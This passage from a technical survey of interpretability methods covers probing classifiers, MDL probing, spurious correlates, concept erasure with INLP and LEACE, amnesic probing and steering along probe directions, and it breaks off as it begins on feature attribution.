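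One check is to measure how much more information the activations give about a property than a trivial baseline does. Pimentel and colleagues define this gain as I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)), where T is the property, R the activations, and c a function that reduces an activation vector to the identity of its word. They show that with perfect probes the gain equals the information that the sentence provides about T beyond the word itself, so it depends on the language and not on the network.

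They estimated the gain from using BERT instead of fastText word vectors, which ignore context, in eleven languages. In English, a part-of-speech tag carries 3.61 bits of uncertainty. The best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits and the best probe on fastText left 0.39, so the gain was 0.16 bits. The estimated gain for these tags was positive in only five languages, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits. For the type of link between two words, BERT did better in all eleven languages, by at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

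A true gain cannot be negative. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to the difficulty of fitting probes to limited data. That seems right, but it also shows that their numbers reflect both information and how easily a probe can learn from each kind of vector. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this, and end by asking for a rigorous account of what they call "ease of extraction".

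One account limits the computation a probe may do. In 2020 Xu and colleagues, whom Pimentel and colleagues mention in a footnote, defined usable information relative to a family V of permitted probes:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Here H_V(T | R) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any probe in V can reach from the activations, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach without them. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(T) − H_V(T | R) is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, processing the activations can increase this difference. In the earlier example, the coordinates h₁ and h₂ are each 1 or −1, and the label is "yes" when they agree. A linear probe gets 0 bits from them. If the next layer combines them as the MLP probe did, giving 2 when they agree and 0 when they differ, a linear probe on that layer gets 1 bit. Mutual information is 1 bit at both layers.

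This makes sense of the claim that a network "extracts" a property its input already determined. But the result depends on V, which the researcher has to choose and justify. A good justification is that the network's later layers can compute what the probes in V compute.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease differently, by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Spelling out a label with K possible values takes log₂ K bits. A good probe shortens the message, but the receiver also needs the probe, so the total includes the bits needed to describe it.

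Their online code pays that cost without ever sending the probe. The sender spells out the first t₁ labels. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its probabilities to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until no labels remain. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(y_i | h_i)

where the sum runs over all later labels y_i, h_i is the activation vector, and p_i is the probability from the latest probe. A probe that needs few examples starts saving bits early.

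This made-up example compares two sets of 800 balanced yes/no labels. One set follows a simple pattern in the activations, while the other requires the probe to memorise many separate cases. The table gives the number of labels in each block multiplied by the average bits per label.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Simple pattern | Memorised cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 100 × 1 = 100 | 100 × 1 = 100 |
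| 101–200 | first 100 | 100 × 0.3 = 30 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 |
| 201–400 | first 200 | 200 × 0.2 = 40 | 200 × 0.7 = 140 |
| 401–800 | first 400 | 400 × 0.1 = 40 | 400 × 0.4 = 160 |
| Total bits | | 210 | 490 |

Without a probe, either message would take 800 bits. Both probes might reach the same accuracy after training on all 800 labels, in which case final accuracy alone would not distinguish them.

Voita and Titov found this pattern in ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's data and a large MLP probe. On the word vectors below the first layer, the probe's accuracy was 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the control tags, so its selectivity was negative. But the code for the real tags was much shorter, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the control tags. At the first layer, the real tags took 96 kilobits and the control tags 515. Across ten probe designs tested on those word vectors, accuracy was higher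 on the control tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

The method also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. On a larger tagging dataset, a probe got 97.8% accuracy from ELMo's trained first layer and 95.7% from a random one, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. A second version of the method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that take more bits than they save. It gave similar results. For probes on ELMo's first layer, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the control tags.

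A clearer pattern gives a shorter code, and the researcher doesn't have to tune the probe's size first. Code length still depends on the family of probes and how they learn, and it doesn't identify which pattern the probe uses. If the label correlates with sentence length, a probe that reads sentence length will have a very short code.

### Is the probe reading something else?

A probe can rely on correlated properties even when the right one is easy to read and sufficient by itself. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Their setting favours the probe, because the concept has its own coordinates, separate from those for the network's main task, and the concept's coordinates alone classify every example correctly. They assume a probe that maximises its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest examples.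 Logistic regression without a penalty approaches this solution on separable data if trained long enough. If the main-task coordinates also separate the examples nearest the boundary, the probe will give weight to those coordinates.

An example with four points shows why. Let the first coordinate be the concept and the second an unrelated feature, and put the "yes" examples at (1, 1) and (3, −1) and the "no" examples at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of the first coordinate always gives the right answer, while the sign of the second does so half the time. A probe that uses only the first coordinate has a margin of 1, set by (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A probe that weights both equally has the largest possible margin, √2 (about 1.41). The largest-margin probe therefore relies on the unrelated feature as much as on the concept, and it misclassifies a new "yes" example at (1, −2).

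When the correlation extends to the whole dataset, a probe's accuracy can stay high even after the concept is gone from the network. If the concept label and the main-task label agree on a share κ of the examples, a probe that detects only the main-task label is right on exactly that share. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa, to detect when one sentence contradicts another, and used the presence of negation words such as "nobody" or "never" as the concept. They then trained the network adversarially to make a probe for negation fail. The probe's accuracy levelled off above 50%, at a value that rose with κ.

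Kumar and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the training had removed the concept completely, because contradiction still predicts negation. They add that an accuracy of κ doesn't prove the concept is gone. Some of it seems to have remained in their experiments, since the classifier still relied somewhat on negation. The probe's overall accuracy therefore can't show whether the training removed the concept.

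The examples on which the two labels disagree are more useful. If κ is 0.9, a probe that reads only contradiction gets 90% overall and 0% on this minority. Kumar and colleagues compare a probe's minority accuracy with that of a clean probe, which they train on examples that all share one main-task label, so that the label cannot help it:

spuriousness = |1 − (minority accuracy of the probe) / (minority accuracy of the clean probe)|

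The score is 0 if the two probes do equally well and 1 if the first gets every minority example wrong. The test requires labels for the correlated property, so it works only for confounds the researcher has thought of.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether probes for truth still work on negated statements, in a study that Yetman (2025) discusses in *Representation in large language models*. They trained probes on the activations of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using six sets of true and false statements, and got accuracies between 72.2% and 97.3%. On negated versions of the statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. It stayed poor even when the training data included the original statements and other negated examples. They concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that coincides with truth in the training sets but not in general.

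Scores below chance fit this explanation well. A probe might respond to how strongly "Paris" and "France" are associated. It would then be right about "Paris is in France" and wrong about "Paris is not in France", because adding "not" makes the sentence false without changing the association.

Yetman accepts that a probe may detect a correlate of truth instead of truth itself, but thinks probing remains largely sound. Networks of all kinds learn shortcuts, and a probe that detects a correlate still shows that the activations carry information about truth, if indirectly. Similarly, neurons in the visual cortex respond directly to patterns on the retina, and the brain treats their firing as information about objects. Yetman also argues that if every probe a researcher tries fails, this is good evidence that neither the property nor its correlate is present.

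The comparison with vision works only while the correlation holds. Retinal patterns indicate objects consistently across scenes, but the Paris–France feature matches truth in affirmative sentences and reverses in negated ones, so in an equal mixture of the two it carries no information about truth. A claim that the activations carry information about truth therefore needs to specify the kind of sentence. The argument from failed probes is also weaker than it sounds, because, as Yetman says elsewhere in the paper, one probe's failure is poor evidence of absence. Levinstein and Herrmann's result is therefore evidence against these probes as truth detectors, but LLaMA may still represent truth in some other form.

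Sometimes the dataset makes it impossible to tell which property a probe detects. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, which they took to represent deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abductive reasoning is inference to the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type had its own benchmark, so a probe trained to identify the benchmark would have had exactly the same labels.

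Sahoo and colleagues tried to remove the influence of format by predicting the activations from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, then subtracting the prediction. A probe trained on the remainder was about 33.5% accurate, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the whole separation. The result cannot support this, because each type of reasoning corresponds to one benchmark. Subtracting the benchmark's contribution therefore gives the three groups nearly the same average activation, and a logistic probe then does best by ignoring the activations. The probe would have scored near chance even if the model did reason in three different ways. Sahoo and colleagues partly concede this, noting that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and leave for later a version that removes only the effects of option count and length.

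Some separate evidence suggests that the model reasons in much the same way throughout. Matching its written reasoning to descriptions of the three types gave the benchmark's intended type in 42.5% of cases, compared with 33.3% by chance. This result depends on how good the descriptions are. The probing experiment does show that 100% accuracy on this dataset is not evidence of distinct reasoning modes. Finding such evidence would require problems of all three types in the same format and on the same subjects.

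### The order of the checks

Readers of a probing result can save effort by checking the dataset first, because no later test can correct for a label that coincides with another property of the data.

1. List what varies with the label: source, format, length, topic, position, particular words. If one of them matches the label exactly, as in Sahoo and colleagues' data, stop there. The experiment needs new data.
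2. Look for a probe trained without the network, on the raw input or on context-free word vectors, and on each item from the list by itself. The network's score matters only where it exceeds these.
3. Look for the same procedure on networks with random weights. There should be several, because one random network gives no idea of the spread, and the paper should state whether the embeddings were random too.
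4. Check how much the probe could have learned alone. This takes a control task built around the likeliest shortcut, or a code length for the real and control labels. If a large probe has low selectivity, see whether a smaller one reaches the same accuracy.
5. Find the score on examples where the label and its usual companions come apart, such as negated statements, or prompts that mention weapons but are harmless. Average accuracy on a held-out part of the same dataset cannot replace this, because the held-out part has the same correlations.

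If a probe fails step 2 or 3, the property is still decodable, but that can't be attributed to the network's training. Failing step 5 is more serious, because it means the probe detects something other than the property it is named for.

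## Testing whether the model uses what a probe decodes

A probe can pass all of these checks and still decode information that the network doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) probed networks for a property that could not help with the task they were trained on. The task was to decide whether one sentence makes another true, makes it false, or leaves the matter open. From a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network tell the three answers apart. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large sample of the full collection, where tense varies.

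Probes for tense did equally well after past-tense training and after ordinary training. In a recurrent network that averages its hidden states over the sentence, the probe was 82.8% accurate after the first and 82.9% after the second, compared with 50% for guessing. Training only on singular subjects, or only on singular objects, gave the same result for grammatical number. The probe's test sentences used different key words from its training sentences, so it could not have memorised the answers word by word.

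Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the same design. Accuracy was still about the same whether or not tense varied in training. They then built an artificial task to test whether a network keeps useless information by itself. The network had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter, and half of the strings had a c inserted at a random later position. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe did worse on networks with fewer hidden units, which suggests that networks with spare capacity tend to keep parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task.

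The automatic sorting by tense agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so the past-tense data probably included some examples in other tenses. The experiment with strings doesn't have this problem. But both experiments show only that the task did not require the property. Changing the property might still change the trained network's answer, and a researcher has to make that change to find out.

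### Removing a property from the activations

The simplest way to remove a property is to subtract the part of each activation vector that lies along the probe's direction. For a probe with weight vector w, this projection is

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

If the activation is h = (3, 4) and the probe direction is w = (1, 1), then w·h = 7 and w·w = 2. The researcher subtracts 3.5 × (1, 1) from h, which leaves h′ = (−0.5, 0.5). The probe's score for h′ is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Every other activation also scores 0 after the same step, so the score no longer distinguishes them. The network then continues its computation from h′, and the researcher compares its output with the original output.

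A new probe may still succeed, because the property can also correlate with other directions. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore repeats the removal until a new linear classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. In each round, the researcher trains a classifier on what is left and projects out its directions. A round can remove as many directions as the property has labels, so the total can run into the hundreds.

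Linear erasure has succeeded when no linear probe can beat a constant guess. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that this happens if and only if every class has the same mean activation. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all the classes share one mean, the probe can therefore do no better than if every example were at that point, where it would give the same answer for all of them. If the means differ, some linear probe beats a constant guess.

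Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance. With μ as the average activation, the formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the labels after rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. An older alternative, mean projection, projects out the differences between class means in one step, without rescaling.

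The four true and false statements used earlier to compare probes also show how these methods differ. Truth added (1, 1) or (−1, −1) to the activation, and an unrelated feature added (0, 3) or (0, −3).

| | True: (1, 4) | True: (1, −2) | False: (−1, 2) | False: (−1, −4) | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 11 |
| Mean projection | (−1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, −1.5) | (−1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, −1.5) | 6.5 |
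| LEACE | (0, 3) | (0, −3) | (0, 3) | (0, −3) | 2 |

The first INLP classifier uses the first coordinate, and projection sets that coordinate to zero. The second coordinate still averages 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, so INLP needs another round to erase truth completely, and that round also removes the unrelated feature. Mean projection changes the two values of the unrelated feature but keeps them distinct. LEACE measures truth with the first coordinate (the filter) and subtracts that amount of the pattern (1, 1), which recovers the unrelated feature exactly.

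### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to test what BERT relies on when it predicts words. They removed six grammatical and semantic properties, one at a time, from the activations of BERT's last layer, then passed the edited activations to the step that chooses a word. In the results below, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT got about 94% of words right when nothing was removed. As a control, they removed as many randomly chosen directions from the 768-dimensional activations as INLP had removed.

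| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
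| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could easily find phrase boundaries, yet removing the information about them did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six points are too few to show that the two are uncorrelated in general, and the number of removed directions varied greatly. But the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that a high probe score does not guarantee that the model uses the property at that layer.

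The study's most convincing evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information is the kind of mistakes it made without it. Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT and removed part-of-speech information, defined by a set of 12 tags. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but by only 9 points on nouns. In the examples they inspected, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and" and "say" instead of "of". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb in 200 cases before the removal and in 3,982 after it. Random damage would also lower accuracy, but it probably wouldn't replace grammatical words with nouns and verbs so often.

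As another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the damaged model as extra inputs and retrained its final step. This should restore performance if the removal took out only the property. It did for five of the six properties, but for the sixth, the type of grammatical link, accuracy reached only 73.8%, so the removal had evidently destroyed other information too.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment on the three properties for which they could get the data. The table gives BERT's accuracy after removal, with accuracy after random removal in parentheses.

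| Property removed | INLP, original | INLP, repeated | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of link | 7.1 (12.3) | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 12.3 (56.5) | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 61.9 (89.7) | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

All the methods brought new probes down to roughly the level of guessing, but mean projection and LEACE needed only 41, 45 and 12 directions. For the type of link, BERT lost 87 points in the original study, but only 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Most of the original loss therefore seems to have come from damage to other information. Removing any of these properties still hurts BERT more than a random removal does, so the conclusion that BERT uses them holds, but the original study greatly overstated how much it depends on them.

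In the repeated INLP runs, removing random directions did more harm than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP gives no evidence that the model uses those two properties. However, the random control may have removed too much. In their runs with hidden words, INLP's 738 directions for the type of link overlapped so heavily that removing them lowered the rank of the activations (the number of independent dimensions they occupy) by only 425. Random directions overlap much less. After random removal, the activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.19 with the originals, compared with 0.50 after INLP. With mean projection, random removal made the smaller change, leaving a similarity of 0.97 compared with 0.81 for targeted removal. Since removing the same number of directions can change the activations by very different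 amounts, a better control would also match the size of the change.

### What a removal can and cannot show

Elazar and colleagues require a removal to take out the whole property (completeness) and leave everything else unchanged (selectivity). Selectivity in this sense is unrelated to the difference between a probe's scores on real and control tasks, which is also called selectivity. *Decodability is Not Causality* builds on work by Canby and colleagues (2025), who judge interventions by the same two requirements. Researchers can check both by training new probes after the removal. A probe for the target property should do no better than guessing, and probes for other properties should do as well as before.

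If a removal is not selective, a drop in performance may have nothing to do with the target. The 87-point loss for grammatical links is the clearest case. Correlated properties are harder to deal with than excess directions, because even one direction can mix two properties. Kumar and colleagues showed that a probe will often give weight to a correlated feature, so projecting out such a probe's direction removes some of that feature too.

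If a removal is incomplete, an unchanged output is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information, because the network may still have it in another form or place. Suppose two token positions each hold the same label as 1 or −1, and the network answers according to the sign of their sum. Erasing the label at one position changes the sum from 2 to 1, or from −2 to −1, so no answer changes. The network was using both copies, but either is enough to determine the sign. Some networks also have components that compensate only after another component is disabled. The section on how causal tests can mislead discusses these.

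When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information (12 tags) from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had rebuilt a linearly readable version, perhaps from other tokens or from nonlinear traces that INLP leaves behind. To prevent this, Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer in turn, a method they call concept scrubbing. It prevents linear recovery at each layer, but nonlinear traces can still pass to later layers.

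Removing information at one layer also tests only whether the model uses it after that layer. Removing phrase boundaries at BERT's last layer had no measurable effect, but when words in the input were hidden, removing phrase boundaries did the most harm around layers 5 to 7. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT processes phrase boundaries earlier and no longer needs them at the end. Showing that the model does not use them would require removing them at many layers.

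In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) edit the sentence instead of the activations, because they doubt that anyone can guarantee an activation edit is selective. Their program changes the gender of a Spanish noun and adjusts the article and adjective to match, so "el programador talentoso" (the talented programmer, masculine) becomes "la programadora talentosa". A probe that predicted the noun's gender from sentence-level activations was more than 90% accurate on ordinary sentences. Its accuracy fell to about 60% when the data also included the altered versions, so it had apparently relied on words that tend to occur with one gender. The researchers also found that the language model RoBERTa was much more likely to predict "beautiful" for feminine nouns and "rational" for masculine ones.

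Editing the sentence gives much better control over what changes, and it shows that gender affects the output. But it also changes the input to every layer, so the experiment can't establish whether the effect passes through the direction that a probe has found. Testing that still requires editing the activations.

### Editing along the probe's direction

Instead of removing a property, a researcher can give it a new value. The smallest change that raises a linear probe's reading by δ is

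Δh = δ w / (w·w)

In the earlier example, with h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 1), the reading is 7. Adding (1, 1) to h gives (4, 5) and raises the reading to 9. Such an edit is a stricter test than removal because we can predict a particular new output, the one that would be correct for a reading of 9. Damage to the network can make its answers worse, but it is unlikely to produce that output.

The best-known success comes from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained nonlinear probes to decode the contents of each square from the activations. When they edited the activations until the probes decoded a different board, the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on that board. This worked even for boards that no real game could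 reach, so the network could not simply have been recalling games. Nanda and colleagues (2023) later changed the network's predictions in a similar way by editing activations along the directions of linear probes. Their probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that the penalty on large weights, a detail of the fitting procedure that many researchers would consider minor, can affect whether an accurate probe supplies a usable direction. The paper compares ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, with ridge regression at a range of penalties.

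Their first test used a small transformer that an earlier team had trained on sequences from an artificial random process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, the network has to track how probable each state is, given the symbols so far. The correct prediction for any set of probabilities is known exactly, so they could check whether an edit had the right effect. Edits made with the best ridge probe produced outputs close to the correct predictions, with a mean squared error of 0.002. With the unpenalised probe, the error was 0.21 and the output hardly changed, although this probe read the probabilities about 40 times more accurately.

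The second test used Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, and the birth years of 8,000 people. Each prompt had the form "[name] was born in 19", so the next digit gives the decade. The researchers paired a base person with a source person. At layer 8, on the last token of the name, they replaced the base activation's component along a candidate direction with the source's. They then compared the decade the model predicted with the source person's real birth decade. For reference, they also trained a direction on the results of such swaps, a method called distributed alignment search.

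| Direction | Probe's squared error | Squared error in decades after the swap | Angle to the direction trained on swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Trained on swaps | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

Swapping along the most accurate probe's direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention, so that direction had no detectable effect. The ridge probe was nearly four times worse at reading the birth year, but swapping along its direction about halved the error. It came close to the direction trained on swaps, even though its weights were fitted only to predict birth years.

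### Why the most accurate probe can fail

The reason lies in how regression divides its weight among directions. Emneby and colleagues first express the activations in terms of their principal components, which are directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. The fitting problem then splits into a separate one for each direction. Let z_j be the position of example j along one such direction and f_j its target value, both with mean zero. The weight w on that direction minimises

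Σ (w z_j − f_j)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Σ z_j f_j / (Σ z_j² + λ). Dividing the top and bottom by the number of examples n, we get

weight = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

Without a penalty, the weight on a direction is its covariance with the target divided by its variance. A direction in which the activations barely vary can therefore get a very large weight from a tiny covariance. In a finite sample, even an unrelated direction almost always has some covariance with the target by chance.

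Suppose there are 100 examples and the penalty λ is 1, so λ/n = 0.01. The network uses one direction, which has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the target. Another direction is noise, with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001 with the target. If the target has variance 1, a noise direction with this variance typically has a covariance of about that size by chance.

| | Weight without penalty | Weight with penalty |
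|---|---|---|
| Used direction | 1 / 4 = 0.25 | 1 / 4.01 ≈ 0.25 |
| Noise direction | 0.001 / 0.0001 = 10 | 0.001 / 0.0101 ≈ 0.10 |

The unpenalised probe points almost entirely along the noise, at 89° to the direction the model uses. The ridge penalty reduces this angle to 22°. If base and source differ by 4 units along the used direction, swapping their components along the ridge probe's direction moves the base by about 3.5 of those units, while swapping along the unpenalised probe's direction moves it by 0.0025.

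This explanation fits the birth-year results. The activations varied about 180 times less along the unpenalised probe's direction than along the ridge probe's. But ridge regression does not just select the direction that varies most. The chosen ridge probe gave little weight to the top principal component, whose variance was about 6,700 times that along the probe's direction. As the penalty grows very large, the weights become proportional to the activations' covariances with the target, so a high-variance direction uncorrelated with the target still gets no weight.

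An ordinary held-out test would have caught the problem on birth years. The error of 0.067 was measured on the examples used to fit the probe. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the data, the unpenalised probe's error rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the ridge probe. But accurate prediction on held-out data does not guarantee that the model uses what a probe decodes. In the small transformer, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out examples about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, yet it had no effect on the output. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of its squared weight. Variation that small might be little more than rounding error, so it is unclear how often other networks have the same problem.

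The evidence in favour of ridge regression is weaker than the evidence against using no penalty. The formula shows why an unpenalised probe can end up in useless directions, but not that a penalised one will find the directions the network uses. Emneby and colleagues also chose the penalty that gave the lowest error after intervention, which favours the ridge probe in a comparison on that same error. They chose among only about a dozen settings, so the advantage is probably small, but choosing on one set of swaps and testing on another would have been better. The language-model result comes from one model and one attribute, and the theory covers regression on continuous targets, while most probes are logistic. Control was also only partial, since even after the best swaps the squared error was 6.4, which means the prediction was typically off by about two and a half decades.

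### Directions with a partial effect

A probe's direction can also affect the model's behaviour but account for only a small part of it. In the Gemma-2-9B-Instruct experiment described earlier, removing the sparse-autoencoder features that a truth probe shared with the model flipped far more answers than removing features that mattered only to the probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* also reports that removing the probe's entire direction flipped only 18% of answers, although the probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98.

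Removing 16 shared features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", as we'd expect if the features supply evidence for "True". The model had been prompted to answer wrongly, and its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so removing the features did not make it more honest. Removing the largest shared set in the main comparison, which had 54 features, flipped 27% of answers, more than removing the whole probe direction did. Some of the set's effect must therefore come from parts of the activation that the probe doesn't read.

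The 16 features best aligned with the probe's weights flipped 6% of answers. When the researchers also took into account how strongly each feature was active, the 16 they picked flipped 17.6%. A feature may line up perfectly with a probe but have little effect because it is rarely active. So the experiment shows that the probe's weights by themselves are a poor guide to causes, not that probes are useless for finding them. It covers only one layer of one model, and it relies on a sparse autoencoder that reproduces the activations imperfectly.

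Removal and editing can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same direction. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked language models cause-and-effect questions in which the evidence in the prompt contradicted common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Linear probes recovered the answer supported by the evidence in at least 97% of cases, but the models' yes-or-no answers were right in only 35 to 53%.

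In a study of Qwen2.5-7B, researchers took pairs of prompts that asked about opposite causal directions and found a direction in activation space that captured how the activations differed within a pair. Removing it cut the difference between the model's output distributions for the two prompts by 96%, while removing a random direction had no effect. But when they moved the activations along this direction, accuracy changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. Copying the whole activation vector from a matching common-sense question corrected 57% of the model's wrong answers.

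Ding and Zhang conclude that the model uses the direction, although the direction alone doesn't control the answer. But erasing all linearly readable information about the label with LEACE, another of their controls, reduced the difference between the outputs by only 22%. Most of the 96% therefore seems to come from something other than the linearly readable answer. Since the direction was built from paired prompts, it may capture other differences between them, such as which event the prompt names as the cause. A late activation vector copied from another question also contains most of what determines that question's answer, so the 57% is weak evidence about the probed direction.

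### Does readability come before use?

A direction might be readable early in training but start to affect the output only later. Xun (2026) tested this in *Lagged Coupling* on six Pythia models, which are open language models, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using copies of each saved at eight stages of training. At every size, a probe could read the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.990 after only 1,000 training steps. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage. Four early combinations showed a harmful effect, and one showed a helpful effect that had disappeared by the next stage.

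Xun describes this as representations becoming readable before they become causal. The claim that they become readable is well supported for these tasks, but steering mostly had no effect, even at the end of training. The results therefore show a lasting gap more than a delay. With 48 tests at Xun's threshold, chance would produce about two apparent effects, so the five exceptions deserve little weight, although the four harmful ones all occurred within the first 2,000 steps.

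The method also limits what the missing effects can show. For the two largest models, the largest effect observed in the experiment was smaller than the measurement's noise floor, so a similar effect in those models would have gone unnoticed. Xun also edited along the weight vector of a logistic probe, and given Emneby and colleagues' results with regression probes, the models might well use the information through a different direction. Xun's partial replication on two OLMo-2 models agreed with the main result, but under the rules set in advance it counted only as weak support.

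Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found a different order for twelve linguistic properties in two Pythia models. At 19 stages of training, they measured how much of the gradient of the model's prediction loss fell within the directions a probe used, and corrected for the result expected from a control task. For 11 of the 12 properties in the 410-million-parameter model and 9 in the one-billion-parameter model, the loss's sensitivity to those directions reached its first peak before the probe's score rose most steeply.

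The two findings don't directly contradict each other. A gradient measures how the loss would respond to a very small change, while Xun made a larger change and looked at the answer to a specific question. The two studies also looked at different properties. But Wang and colleagues' result makes it hard to treat it as a general rule that properties become readable before they become causal as a model develops.

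### Used but not decodable

A probe can also miss information that the network uses. Huang and Chang (2025) studied vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, after fine-tuning them to count objects. In the middle layers, linear probes read the count poorly from the patches that contained the objects, but swapping those patches' activations strongly affected the answer. In the final layers, the probes read the count easily, but swapping patch activations had little effect.

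When a model counts objects, for example, each patch of the image may hold only the information that an object is there, and a later layer may add these up. A probe on one patch then can't read the total, because no single patch contains it, but changing the patch still changes the total.

The network may also encode the property nonlinearly. In the earlier example, where the label was "yes" when two coordinates, each 1 or −1, agreed, no linear probe could beat guessing. Both classes have the mean (0, 0), so LEACE leaves every activation unchanged. A later layer can still compute whether the coordinates agree, and the network's answer can depend entirely on the result.

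A removal test would show no effect here, even though the network depends entirely on the property. Replacing the whole activation (1, 1) with (1, −1) would reveal the dependence, but a researcher who edits only the directions that a linear probe finds would never make that change.

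## Computing attribution scores

In all these experiments, a researcher had to name a property and label examples of it before looking for it in the network. Feature attribution needs no labels, but the researcher has to make four choices before computing any scores.

### Four choices

1. The output to explain. This has to be a single number, usually the score a classifier gives to one class before converting scores to probabilities. A difference between two scores is often more informative. Suppose a language model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The word "capital" makes both "Sydney" and "Canberra" more likely, so it would get a high score for "Sydney" alone. Explaining the "Sydney" score minus the "Canberra" score cancels the shared part and leaves what favoured the wrong city.
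2. The features or units to score, such as pixels, words, sentences or the neurons of one layer.
3. The baseline input, which stands for the absence of the features. For images it is often an all-black picture.
4. The method.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them make assumptions, and that two methods can disagree about a prediction without either being wrong. One example that can be worked by hand is the function f(x, y) = xy at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6.

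### Gradients

The simplest score for a feature is the gradient, ∂f/∂x_i, the rate at which the output changes when that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all features. For f = xy, the gradient is (y, x), which is (3, 2) at x = 2 and y = 3, so a small increase in x raises the output more than an equal increase in y.

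Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value:

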